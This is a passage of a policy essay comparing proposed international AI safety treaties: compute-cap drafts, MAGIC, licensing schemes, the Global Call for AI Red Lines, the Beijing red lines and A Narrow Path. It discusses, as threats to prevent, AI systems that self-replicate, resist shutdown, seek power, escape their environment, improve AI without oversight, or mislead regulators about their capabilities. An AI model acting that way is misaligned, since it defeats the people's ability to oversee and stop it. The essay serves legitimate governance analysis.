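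The White House has also increased its control over the centre. It removed a new director after four days in April 2026, reportedly because he had worked for Anthropic. In June, officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. By November the centre had no permanent head, and two former officials said that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). This arrangement might bring the centre more prominence and money, as some people thought, but it would also make a finding against an American company hard to separate from the president's wishes.

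The UK institute has about eight times the American centre's budget and appears to have more influence within its own government. It gathers evidence for policymakers and neither approves nor bans models. Its weakness as a declaring body is that the most advanced models come from abroad. In September 2026 the press reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them. The institute wrote that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

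On 12 October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). The institute now depends on voluntary agreements for access, so a treaty could help by making access a legal duty.

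China is the hardest case. The essay names it among the countries with safety institutes, although it had no official one. Scholefield and colleagues instead list five Chinese bodies, including a standards committee, TC260, and two research organisations, the Shanghai AI Lab and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Those two also develop AI models, so even their independence from developers is in doubt.

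A treaty could require governments to change all this by law. The institutes already have an international network, but its work is to share methods, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. Drafters could leave the testing to the institutes and have a separate international body make the declaration. Barten said in his interview that supporters of the treaty were already debating whether a network of institutes or one global organisation should decide.

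### How readers responded

Much of the published discussion took place on internet forums, where readers wanted more detail than the essay gave. In the LessWrong thread *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, one reader asked for draft treaty language and was told that none was public yet but a paper was coming. A contributor to *A Narrow Path* offered help. The published paper contained recommendations but no treaty articles. Readers also asked how governments would verify compliance, which the paper explains at length, and whether the plan was to race to the brink and hope to stop there.

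Another reader complained that the essay's original title announced a solution before the institutes had worked out its crucial details. Barten changed the title for the forum and acknowledged that others would have to decide when to pause.

A commenter in the LessWrong thread objected to Barten's hope that Donald Trump's government might secure the treaty. The commenter pointed out that the Trump circle's interest in powerful AI came largely from a wish to build it before China did, which was nearly the opposite of the treaty's aim. Barten did not disagree. He thought that taking powerful AI seriously was often a first step towards worrying about it, but conceded that it could also increase the risk.

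When the paper came out, a reader doubted that dominant states would give up their advantage, and compared the problem to getting large polluters to accept carbon limits. The reader suggested that the EU, the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations could lead instead. Barten's reply on the Existential Risk Observatory's page only thanked the reader for an "interesting approach". The incentives described in the paper as most promising, trade and a share in AI's benefits, are a partial answer. But they would mainly attract countries that are behind in AI, and the treaty can't work without the two leading countries.

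In *The case for a conditional AI safety treaty, with Otto Barten*, Barten reported "giant support" for some treaty of this kind among people who work on existential risk, though he said that campaigners at PauseAI and Stop AI did not really share this view. He supported PauseAI's work, but said he would find it hard to use the power to pause AI even if he had it, because AI was probably not yet dangerous enough.

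When an interviewer asked whether governments would ever agree without a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, Barten was unsure. He conceded that relations between the United States and China were bad for cooperation, but hoped that opinion would shift as AI became visibly more capable. In the Observatory's surveys, the share of people who named AI among the three likeliest causes of human extinction fell from 7% to 5%, then rose to 18%. That question did not measure support for a treaty.

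## Treaty drafts built on computing limits

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty leaves the choice of compute threshold to the safety institutes and makes a pause depend on what they find in each model. Most earlier drafts based their restrictions on the compute threshold alone. A developer planning a training run above it would need a licence, or could not start at all, however safe its model might be.

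### Why compute

The main inputs to an AI model are algorithms, data and compute. Algorithms and datasets cost almost nothing to copy, but two companies cannot use the same chip at the same time. Partly for this reason, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, thought that compute may be the easiest of the three to control internationally. Scholefield and colleagues quote a similar argument from Girish Sastry and his co-authors, who call compute "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable".

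Inspectors can detect a large training run because it needs many chips. In 2023 Nvidia's leading AI chip, the H100, could perform about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) a second, and developers typically achieved about 40% of that in training. At that rate, a thousand H100s would take about 29 days to complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) cites an estimate by the researcher Lennart Heim that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably about 30, could gather enough chips to train a state-of-the-art model.

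Governments can cut off a developer's access to computing power through its suppliers. Almost all AI companies work with cloud providers, which already track the size of training runs for business reasons, so a government could order these providers to refuse any run above the limit. It could also stop chip exports to countries that stay outside the treaty.

Compute is also easy to count. For a language model, engineers multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, then by six. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. The developer chooses both numbers before training starts, so a regulator can apply the limit in advance. Hausenloy and colleagues considered this essential because they feared that an AI system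 might improve rapidly during training, and an audit of the finished model would then come too late.

### A global cap with one exempt laboratory

In November 2023, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) set out a full treaty text that Miotti wrote with Akash Wasil. States would regulate AI systems above 10²¹ FLOP, requiring safeguards such as information security, outside audits and numerical risk assessments, and would prohibit systems above 10²⁴ FLOP. Scholefield and colleagues list this draft at 10²¹ FLOP, which is its threshold for regulation rather than prohibition.

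The prohibition covers development, possession and use, for both military and civilian purposes. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which was already on the market, well above the limit, so the United States would have had to order OpenAI to withdraw it. The treaty would take effect 60 days after any two states ratified it, even if neither had an AI industry. A state could leave with six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests.

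Parts of the draft would need revision. It defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, but developers train large models mostly with 16-bit or smaller operations, so a literal count would leave out most of the training computation. It also requires states to declare "large concentrations" of advanced chips but doesn't define "large".

A month earlier, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis had proposed letting one institution exceed such a cap. Their Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) would be the only body in the world permitted to train models above about 10²⁴ FLOP. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks.) Its scientists would work in a closed facility cut off from the internet, perhaps in Singapore, under secrecy agreements backed by the threat of prison.

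They would begin with models of roughly GPT-4's ability and look for designs that they could prove safe. They would slowly build more capable models only after finding such designs, and if they failed they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. The founders expected the first useful results to be scientific tools for narrow tasks, such as medical research. All member states would share these tools.

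*Taking control* combined the laboratory with the cap and set two computing limits. Companies could work freely below the lower limit, but between the two they would have to satisfy a regulator that the risk was acceptable. Only MAGIC could work above the upper limit. In an emergency, officials could use a "kill switch" to halt training or withdraw a model. Governments would rehearse this, for example by arranging with OpenAI to take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. The kill switch is the only part of the plan that resembles a dormant obligation, because officials would use it only once they judged a risk too high.

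Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a single secretive laboratory would probably make slower progress on safety than many competing groups. They consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories instead, though it would be harder to secure. They also warn that MAGIC's discoveries could be dangerous. If its scientists found a way to get the same ability from a smaller model, anyone who stole the method could apply it to the largest models and make them far more capable.

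One reader of the treaty draft objected to any exemption of this kind, arguing that if nobody knows how to build such systems safely, an international laboratory doesn't either, and that if the work is safe enough for the laboratory, governments will want to do it themselves. The proposal partly answers this, because a laboratory without competitors can stop without falling behind. But this works only while its member governments are willing to wait, and Hausenloy and colleagues leave political feasibility aside. The treaty draft contains no such exemption, though it would commit states to negotiate in good faith over an agency to study how to control powerful AI.

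*Taking control* hoped that most of the major AI powers would sign within twelve months of the UK's summit of November 2023. None did.

### Licences, pauses and risk levels

The researcher Tolga Bilge also proposed a joint laboratory. According to Scholefield and colleagues, his Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation would reserve training above 10²³ FLOP for the laboratory and prohibit everyone, including the laboratory, from exceeding 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This partly answers the objection to MAGIC, since even the trusted institution would face a limit. But the lower threshold is very strict, since training GPT-3 had already taken three times that much computation.

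Trager and colleagues, who include two Microsoft employees, proposed licences instead of a ban. An International AI Organization would certify that a country regulates its AI industry to an agreed standard. One possible standard would require a licence for any model trained with more than a set amount of compute, such as 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer would tell its national regulator in advance how it planned to train the model and on which hardware, and either the developer or an outside tester would assess the risks. AI companies and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would also need licences.

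Certified countries would refuse imports that rely on AI from uncertified ones, and could refuse to export chips to them. Similarly, the United States can bar a country's airlines if that country's aviation safety oversight falls short of international standards. Certification could also require a country to impose these trade restrictions, so that enforcement would happen by default and governments would need to make a political effort to avoid it. The weakness is that if one large market left the system, others might follow.

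The scheme excludes AI that states build for military or intelligence use, because its designers expected military arms control to take much longer. It also leaves inspection of companies to national regulators, so that foreign inspectors have fewer chances to learn trade secrets. These choices make the scheme easier to accept than Miotti's treaty, but a government could continue the same race in a military programme.

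PauseAI (2024) also proposed a ban, in a treaty it wants every UN member state to sign. States would allow the training of general AI more powerful than GPT-4 only if its safety could be guaranteed. A model would count as more powerful if it had over 10¹² parameters, took over 10²⁵ FLOP to train, or could be expected to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. PauseAI accepts that the pause may never end, because controlling such systems may be impossible. Even a safe system would need strong democratic control before anyone could build it.

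The Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges, which Duncan Cass-Beggs and co-authors proposed in 2024, sets no numerical computing limit. Scholefield and colleagues describe its three levels of risk. While the risk was "tolerable", companies could continue developing models, subject to tests and security rules. Above that level, only an international joint laboratory could develop them, and above an "unacceptable" level, nobody could until adequate safety and control mechanisms existed.

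Of these drafts, this one comes closest to a conditional treaty, because both the start and the end of its prohibition depend on the state of AI. It also leaves the most to later negotiation, since somebody would have to decide what is tolerable. It lists nine possible protocols, covering both AI's risks and the sharing of its benefits.

### Where GPT-4 and Grok 4 fall on the scale

OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute, but outside estimates are about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Estimates for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, are about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The table compares both with the numerical limits.

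| Limit (FLOP) | Rule above the limit | GPT-4, as a multiple of the limit | Grok 4, as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Regulation, under the global cap | 20,000 | 500,000 |
| 10²³ | Joint laboratory only, under Bilge's treaty | 200 | 5,000 |
| 10²⁴ | Licence, under the certification scheme | 20 | 500 |
| 10²⁴ | Ban under the global cap, or MAGIC only | 20 | 500 |
| 10²⁵ | Ban unless safety is guaranteed, under the global pause | 2 | 50 |
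| 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Ban for everyone, under Bilge's treaty | 0.8 | 20 |

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 before any of these drafts appeared, exceeded every limit except the highest. It was so close to that limit that a 25% error in the estimate of its training compute would have changed its legal status, so a treaty could not rely on outside estimates. Grok 4 exceeds all the limits. Bilge's treaty would ban anyone from building it, while the certification scheme would only require xAI to get a licence.

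Most of these limits are therefore, by design, standing rules that would have applied from the first day. Hausenloy and colleagues called for an immediate restriction, and *Taking control* set its limit at 10²⁴ FLOP partly on the grounds that AI already performed at human level on some difficult tasks. PauseAI wanted to stop models more powerful than GPT-4, but its limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would also forbid anyone to train GPT-4 itself again.

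Lawmakers have set higher computing limits than the treaty drafts, and have mostly asked developers to report models above those limits, whereas the drafts asked states to ban them. Scholefield and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act treats general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP.

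### How a fixed limit loses its force

If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, as in the estimate given earlier, a fixed limit will allow 3⁴ = 81 times as much effective compute after four years. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP agreed in 2023 would then allow the equivalent of 8.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP by 2027, or about four times GPT-4's estimated training compute. The effect is already visible in DeepSeek-R1, which took about a fifth of GPT-4's estimated compute and is better than the original GPT-4 at mathematics and programming.

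A cap might slow progress, because researchers could no longer test ideas on the largest models, or it might speed progress up, because better algorithms would be the only legal way to improve. The threefold figure comes from a period without a cap, so it doesn't show which effect would be larger.

The drafters expected algorithms to improve and planned to lower their limits. Miotti's treaty requires the parties to meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds, which it calls "imperfect proxies". Trager and colleagues say their figure would need adjusting as algorithms improve. Heim and Leonie Koessler, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, think regulators should revise thresholds as often as "every couple of months". At the assumed rate of progress, algorithmic efficiency would rise 20% in two months and 200% in a year.

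Miotti's text is unclear about who would change the computing limit. A yearly conference would review it and a new agency would adjust it, but the treaty only obliges states to negotiate the agency's creation. A state whose companies benefit from a loose limit could delay those talks. Drafters could avoid this by making the limit fall automatically by two-thirds each year unless the parties agreed otherwise. The agency could also lift the ban if it found compelling evidence that it could build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

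Lowering the limit also makes it harder to enforce. To have the same effect after four years, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. A thousand H100s need 29 days for a run at the original limit, while a dozen could complete a run at the lower limit in the same time. Inspectors can probably find a thousand chips but would have much more trouble finding a dozen. The lower limit would also begin to apply to ordinary university research.

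PauseAI expects that training a potentially superintelligent model may one day cost a few thousand dollars or less, perhaps on consumer hardware. It suggests considering limits on publishing more efficient training methods and on improving chips. Scher and colleagues likewise combine FLOP limits with a ban on dangerous research. Such measures address the advances that weaken compute limits, but governments would have to restrict research and publication, which the drafters had hoped to avoid by choosing compute.

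### Is compute a fair measure of danger?

Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, made the best-known criticism of computing limits in 2024. As Scholefield and colleagues summarise it, the link between compute and capability is an observed pattern rather than a scientific law, so compute is a limited guide to risk. A small model trained on biological data could be more dangerous than a large one trained to write advertisements. Better prompts or access to tools can also make a finished model more capable without changing its training compute.

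Heim and Koessler reply that compute should serve as an "initial filter" for picking out models that deserve a closer look. They also argue that the alternatives are worse, because there is no standard measure of training data quality, differences in model design are hard to quantify, and parameters are harder to monitor than compute. PauseAI's third test, expected capability, is closest to what people fear, but the campaign admits that capabilities are hard to predict.

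The idea of a filter is a good defence of licensing but a weaker defence of a ban. Under licensing, the developer of a large but harmless model loses some time while a regulator examines it and can then proceed, whereas a ban forbids the model without a closer look. Supporters of the ban have to argue that forbidding some harmless models does little harm compared with a catastrophe. *Taking control* makes a version of this argument, noting that most AI development uses far less than 10²⁴ FLOP. That was persuasive in 2023, but it becomes less so each time the limit has to be lowered.

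Miotti's treaty separately bans human-level AI, however little compute it takes, to cover dangerous models below the compute limit. It defines human-level AI as AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of intellectual tasks. *Taking control* had already noted that GPT-4 scored better than about 90% of people on the American bar exam, so governments might disagree from the first day about whether existing models were illegal. The compute limit, by contrast, gives them a number to check.

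## Red lines and the 2025 Global Call

Unlike a compute limit, which restricts large models in general, a red line restricts the behaviour people fear. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign launched in September 2025, uses the term for a specific ban on an AI use or behaviour that its organisers consider too dangerous to allow in any circumstances.

Red lines can be limits on use, which apply to people, or limits on behaviour, which apply to how developers build a system. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, uses impersonation as an example of both. A limit on use would forbid a fraudster from using an AI system to imitate someone's voice, even if the system could do it. A limit on behaviour would require developers to build systems that never pretend to be human, even when a user tells them to. Courts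 can punish the fraudster afterwards, but the developer would have to show before release that its system complies, because no fine can deter a behaviour that ends in permanent loss of human control.

A red line forbids something, a trigger brings a duty into force, and a treaty can contain either without the other. The invented clause quoted earlier requires a halt if a system copies itself and resists shutdown, but it does not forbid the copying. Conversely, a treaty could set a standing ban on mass surveillance by AI and leave each state to punish offenders under its own law. A red line becomes conditional only when crossing it, or coming close, obliges someone to act, for example by halting similar projects elsewhere.

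Campaigners do not always distinguish red lines from if-then commitments. The Global Call's FAQ cites, as an example of a red line already in use, OpenAI's rule that it will halt development of models above a critical level of cyber capability until it has specified adequate safeguards. That is an if-then commitment, since development can resume. Global Partners Digital (2026) defines red lines more strictly, reserving them for harms that no safeguard can sufficiently reduce. The difference would matter in a negotiation because a government that accepts an if-then threshold can expect to pass it later with better safeguards, while one that accepts a strict red line gives up the capability for good.

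### The Beijing statement

In March 2024, a group of Chinese and Western scientists agreed on five red lines at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing. The participants included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. They presented the list in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) as a start that later meetings would extend:

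1. **Autonomous replication or improvement.** No AI "should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The rule also covers the creation of new AI systems that are at least as capable.
2. **Power seeking.** No system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
3. **Assisting weapon development.** No system should make it substantially easier to design weapons of mass destruction, or breach the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
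4. **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm.
5. **Deception.** No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other four lines.

All five red lines limit behaviour. The other four depend on the one against deception, because a test for replication is useless if the model can hide its ability to replicate. Three restrict what a system is able to do, so a developer could breach them before its system had done any harm.

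The scientists wrote that the "onus should be on developers to convincingly demonstrate" compliance through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. According to the essay on the OECD site, today's developers probably could not do this. Nobody can reliably trace why a large language model produces a particular answer, and a model trained to imitate people may also pick up human tendencies such as self-preservation.

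If the essay is right, a treaty with the Beijing burden of proof would outlaw the leading models as soon as it took effect, much as a literal limit of 0.002% a year would. If regulators had to prove a breach instead, most of those models would stay legal.

The statement also includes an enforcement plan, under which governments would register AI models and training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds. A country would keep its access to global markets only if an international audit found that its rules met a common standard. This condition resembles the certification scheme of Trager and colleagues.

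### The campaign at the United Nations

The Global Call asked governments to turn this idea into an international agreement. Three organisations ran it: the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), the AI governance organisation The Future Society, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. The journalist and Nobel Peace laureate Maria Ressa announced it on 22 September 2025 at the UN's 80th-anniversary meeting, according to Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025).

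More than 200 people and 70 organisations had signed by then, including ten Nobel laureates and the former presidents of Ireland and Colombia. By July 2026, the campaign counted over 300 people and 90 organisations. Senior staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed as individuals. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as a company, but none of the leading American developers did.

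The signatories want governments to agree on red lines and have them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. The organisers chose that date because they thought delay would leave less technical and political room to act. They cited a forecast, reported by Google DeepMind in 2024, that AI systems might be able to replicate and spread across the internet on their own as early as late 2025, with a median estimate of 2027.

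The call itself contains no list of red lines. The organisers' FAQ gives ten examples, six of them limits on use:

- letting AI make decisions about launching nuclear weapons
- weapons that kill without meaningful human control
- social scoring and mass surveillance
- AI that passes for human without saying so
- child sexual abuse material and manipulative contact with minors
- superhuman persuasion used to manipulate large populations

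The four examples under behaviour are AI assistance with weapons of mass destruction, unauthorised self-replication or significant self-improvement, the uncontrolled release of AI agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure, and systems that people cannot shut down immediately if they lose control. This grouping is loose, since it is a company rather than an AI system that releases an agent.

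Governments had already accepted the principle behind some of the limits on use. The United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans should control nuclear weapons, and all 193 member states of UNESCO adopted a recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance. For the red lines most relevant to loss of control, those on self-replication and shutdown, the FAQ could cite only statements by scientists and civil society groups, not governments.

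### Why the call has no list

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who heads CeSIA and initiated the campaign, explained in comments on LessWrong why it left out specific red lines. He thought that including even one would probably have been "suicidal" for the project. The exact wording was delicate, the core team disagreed about it, and he believed some versions would do more harm than good. He wanted experts and diplomats to settle the wording in negotiations.

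The organisers left out the word "extinction" for a similar reason. Segerie said the word would have kept most of the heads of state and organisations from signing. The text instead warns of losing meaningful human control, which he regarded as the step before most of the worst outcomes.

A critic in the same discussion asked how the call differed from any generic appeal for regulation, and predicted confusion and conflict later, when signatories turned out to want different things. Segerie replied that the call was for an international agreement and firm prohibitions, which goes further than asking companies to run tests. He conceded that limits on behaviour have a troublesome grey area and could be painful to negotiate. But he thought some 300 media mentions of Nobel laureates asking for global AI rules were worth having even if no policy followed.

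The critic has the stronger argument about the treaty. The campaign's definition would fit almost any strict AI law, including a foolish one, so readers can infer little from a signature about which laws the signatory would accept. The omission is easier to defend as a way to get the subject onto the UN's agenda, and Bengio did present the call to the Security Council that week. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* said it would be hard to turn the words into action.

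There is also a democratic case for leaving the choice to governments. The IPU, the world organisation of parliaments, took up the call and described the limit of acceptable risk as a judgement about what a society is willing to accept. That is a good reason for scientists not to decide how much risk to allow, but a weaker reason for them not to propose how to tell whether a model has copied itself without permission, which is largely a technical question.

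Segerie also responded to the complaint that any threshold for AI behaviour would be arbitrary. He argued that safety limits for reactors and aircraft are arbitrary too, and that regulators could have set them ten times higher or lower. He thought having a threshold mattered more than its exact value, and suggested that a technical body could update the details as the science improved. However, nobody can yet estimate whether an AI model meets such a threshold, as engineers can for a reactor.

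### Two hard cases

Self-replication should be one of the easier behaviours to define, because copying involves actions that an observer can identify. The essay on the OECD site contrasts it with power seeking, which might include even asking for more computing power to finish a harmless task. Even so, the Beijing statement and the FAQ define self-replication differently, in ways that would affect real cases.

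| | Beijing statement | Global Call's example |
|---|---|---|
| What it restricts | A system's ability to copy or improve itself | Developing or deploying a system that can replicate or significantly improve itself |
| What humans must provide | Explicit approval and assistance | Explicit authorisation |
| New systems that the AI creates | Included if their abilities are similar or greater | Not mentioned |

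Suppose testers at a safety institute tell a model to copy its weights to a second computer on an isolated network, and it succeeds. The testers approved the copying and supplied the computers, so this breaks neither rule. But both rules concern what a system can do without approval, and a model that copies itself on request can probably also do it unasked, unless it needed help from the testers, such as a password.

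Under the FAQ's wording, the developer might already have broken the rule by building the model, and the test would only reveal the violation. A developer facing penalties would then have a reason not to test. Drafters could prevent this by exempting approved tests from the ban and requiring stricter containment after a successful copy. The red line would then apply only to copying outside the test.

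They would still have to decide how realistic the test must be. According to Segerie, one paper showed that self-replication was possible in principle, but the systems of the time could not yet do it at full scale on the internet. The OECD site essay recommends defining what is clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable, then narrowing the gap case by case. Copying on instruction inside a sealed network would be clearly acceptable, and copying to a stranger's server against instructions would be clearly unacceptable. A model that succeeds only when testers remove some of the usual defences would fall in between.

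Suppose one model designs a better version of another, writes the training code and runs the experiments, and an engineer with no time to check the work clicks "approve". The FAQ's example may not apply, because it covers systems that improve themselves. If it does apply, the click probably counts as explicit authorisation.

The Beijing wording comes closer to what people fear because it covers new systems of similar or greater ability and requires human assistance as well as approval. But it doesn't define assistance. If paying for the chips counts as assistance, every company assists its models. If assistance means understanding and directing the work, the engineer has not provided it, and the company has crossed the red line.

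According to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), experts at a follow-up workshop in London expected governments and companies to use this loophole by citing national security and claiming that superficial human oversight was enough. They also noted that AI systems already help train and improve other AI systems, so any limit on the practice would be contentious.

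One red line they discussed was a ban on systems that update their own weights in real time. Inspectors could probably apply that definition, but it would not stop the model in the example, which trains a separate successor. A rule could instead be based on how fast AI improves, which developers could not get around by having someone approve the work as a formality. Segerie pointed to an OpenAI threshold of this kind, which a model reaches if it produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. However, several generations of models could appear before anyone confirmed a breach. OpenAI therefore pairs the threshold with an earlier sign, an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists.

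### The follow-up and the deadline

After the launch, the organisers began looking for specific red lines. They held six workshops in five countries within six months and spoke with diplomats from more than twenty countries. The New Delhi session, held at an AI Safety Connect event on 18 February 2026, was meant to examine where red lines were already forming. UNESCO's civil society network on AI ethics also set up a subgroup on red lines.

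The organisers report that the same six areas of risk came up independently at every workshop: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. This is modest evidence of agreement, since the workshops built on a campaign whose own examples covered the same areas. Agreement on areas of risk also doesn't settle what to forbid within them. The London workshop was attended by 76 experts from 16 countries, and The Future Society cautions that the participants did not fully agree on the red lines in its report.

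The same report recommends thresholds that would automatically activate stricter restrictions as AI becomes more capable, and could justify slowing or stopping development. This recommendation is the closest the campaign's work comes to a conditional treaty, though the thresholds are "yet to be defined".

The call wanted working rules by the end of 2026, but the organisers' diplomatic plan, even if it had fully succeeded, would only have started treaty negotiations by then. The organisers hoped that states would endorse initial red lines at India's AI summit in February 2026 and list clear ones at UN talks in Geneva in July. By the end of the year, the UN General Assembly would invite negotiations, or a group of willing states would launch them.

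In a funding request on the grant site Manifund, CeSIA asked for $150,000 for diplomatic work in the first half of 2026, estimated the full year's cost at about $400,000, and aimed for a General Assembly resolution in September. Segerie admitted that he had already misjudged the timing once. Some of his colleagues had expected to finish the call within ten days of the Paris summit in February 2025, and his own more cautious estimate was too short by a factor of ten.

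At the end of July 2026, the organisers still stood by their deadline, then five months away. They described the workshops as signs of "potential convergence" and looked to the General Assembly in September and France's G7 presidency, which ran until 31 December. In September, the UN's human rights chief joined the call for agreed red lines (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). Two weeks later, 22 political leaders proposed exploring an institution that would convene governments when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds, but they did not specify the thresholds (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). In late November, about five weeks before the campaign's deadline, the UN secretary-general asked countries to put safeguards in place within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish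 AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026).

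## A Narrow Path and its ban on AI that improves AI

Under the Beijing red line, an AI system may help to build its successor if humans approve and assist. *A Narrow Path*, a plan that Andrea Miotti, Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport published in October 2024, would bar AI systems from any major role in that work. Miotti runs the campaign group ControlAI, and he and Bilge had each worked on earlier treaty drafts based on compute limits. The new plan keeps compute limits and adds direct bans on certain kinds of AI. The ban on AI that improves AI is probably the hardest of these to apply, because AI companies now routinely do much of what it forbids.

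### Three phases

The authors wanted a response to extinction risk that "actually solves the problem for at least 20 years". They also wanted states to agree on it together, because they saw dangers in one state imposing it on the rest. The plan has three phases:

- **Phase 0, Safety.** Countries immediately pass laws and set up regulators to keep anyone from building superintelligence for the next 20 years.
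- **Phase 1, Stability.** International institutions keep these controls from collapsing because of rivalry between states or secret development by states or private groups.
- **Phase 2, Flourishing.** Scientists learn to measure intelligence and to design powerful AI that is safe from the start and stays under human control.

The 20 years are a target for how long the controls should last, not an expiry date. The launch post for *A Narrow Path* gives a number of years only for Phase 0.

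The bans in Phase 0 have no trigger, so a country that adopted them would have to stop some work immediately. Only the later phases are conditional. Phase 2 begins once governments have prevented the development of rogue superintelligence and have a stable international system in place. The launch post describes these outcomes but gives no test for whether they have been achieved. A government eager to build powerful AI could claim both after a few quiet years, even if a more cautious government disputed indefinitely that the system was stable.

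### What Phase 0 would forbid

Phase 0 has four safety conditions. The first is the ban on AI that improves AI. The second rules out systems that can break out of their environment, such as the computers a developer confines them to. The third rules out "unbounded" systems, whose abilities and behaviour developers cannot predict well enough. The fourth limits general intelligence so that no system becomes superhuman across general tasks.

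Licences would enforce the fourth condition. Developers would need a licence for any model above a certain size, which regulators would measure mainly by training compute. Scholefield and colleagues report that further work on measuring training data was also planned. Developers could deploy a system only with a valid safety case. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and be able to shut a model down.

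National regulators, independent of political decision-making, would enforce these rules. They could stop a training run, revoke a licence permanently, have a team fired or prosecute individuals. In extreme cases they could dissolve a company and auction its assets. An international treaty would commit countries to the same rules. Phase 1 would add a joint research project called GUARD, similar in purpose to MAGIC.

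In an emergency, the authorities could call on the developer or the cloud company to shut down a model. A reader of the launch post worried that a company would hesitate because the shutdown would cost it money. The reader suggested letting the regulator shut models down itself, with companies able to sue for damages if the regulator acted needlessly, but later concluded that the plan was probably meant to include something similar in the long run, through controls built into chips.

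### The wording of the ban and the reasons for it

The ban would stop any AI from having "a major role in the research or development of improving AIs". In the plan's examples, an assistant may write trivial functions or correct an engineer's typos, but a language model may not train itself by optimising its own parameters.

A Narrow Path also limits the ban to found systems, its term for AI that developers obtain through mathematical optimisation instead of writing it by hand. A language model is a found system, because training adjusts its parameters automatically until its predictions improve. Without this limit, the ban might have covered training itself, since a training program is software that improves an AI.

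A Narrow Path gives two reasons for banning AI that improves AI. The first is that it could lead to an intelligence explosion that nobody foresees or can manage, so the paper wants any such loop of improvement to stay "slow and supervisable". The second is that someone determined to evade the limits on AI development could use AI to do it.

That second reason matters for the plan's compute limits. If AI researchers doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, the compute needed for a given capability would fall ninefold a year instead of threefold. To have the same effect after four years, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall by a factor of 9⁴, or 6,561, to about 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A single H100 chip could perform that much computation in four and a half days, and inspectors would have little hope of finding every such chip.

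When the plan appeared, one critic thought the ban added little to the other three conditions, because experts disagree about how likely an accidental intelligence explosion is and other measures would do more to stop malicious developers. But those measures include the licence thresholds, which faster research would weaken. It is harder to answer the critic's second objection, that the boundary between major and minor roles would be either too strict to implement or too weak to matter.

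### Four cases

The table applies the wording to four common or emerging activities.

| Activity | Is a found system doing the work? | Is its role major? | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI engineer uses a coding assistant | Yes | Depends on how much it contributes | Legal for typos and trivial functions, unclear beyond that |
| A program searches for the best training settings | Usually not | Often | Usually legal |
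| A model trains on data written by another model | Yes | Yes, if much of the training depends on it | Probably illegal in that case |
| An agent designs and runs its own training experiments | Yes | Yes | Illegal |

The coding assistant is a difficult case because many programmers let one draft a function and then edit it, though they could have written it themselves more slowly. Suppose coding takes half of a research team's time and an assistant makes it five times faster. A project that used to take 100 hours now takes 60, with 50 hours of other work and 10 of coding, so the team works about 1.7 times as fast. A regulator could count the lines of code the assistant wrote, which might be nearly all of them, or measure the pace of research, which less than doubled. The word "major" does not specify which measure to use.

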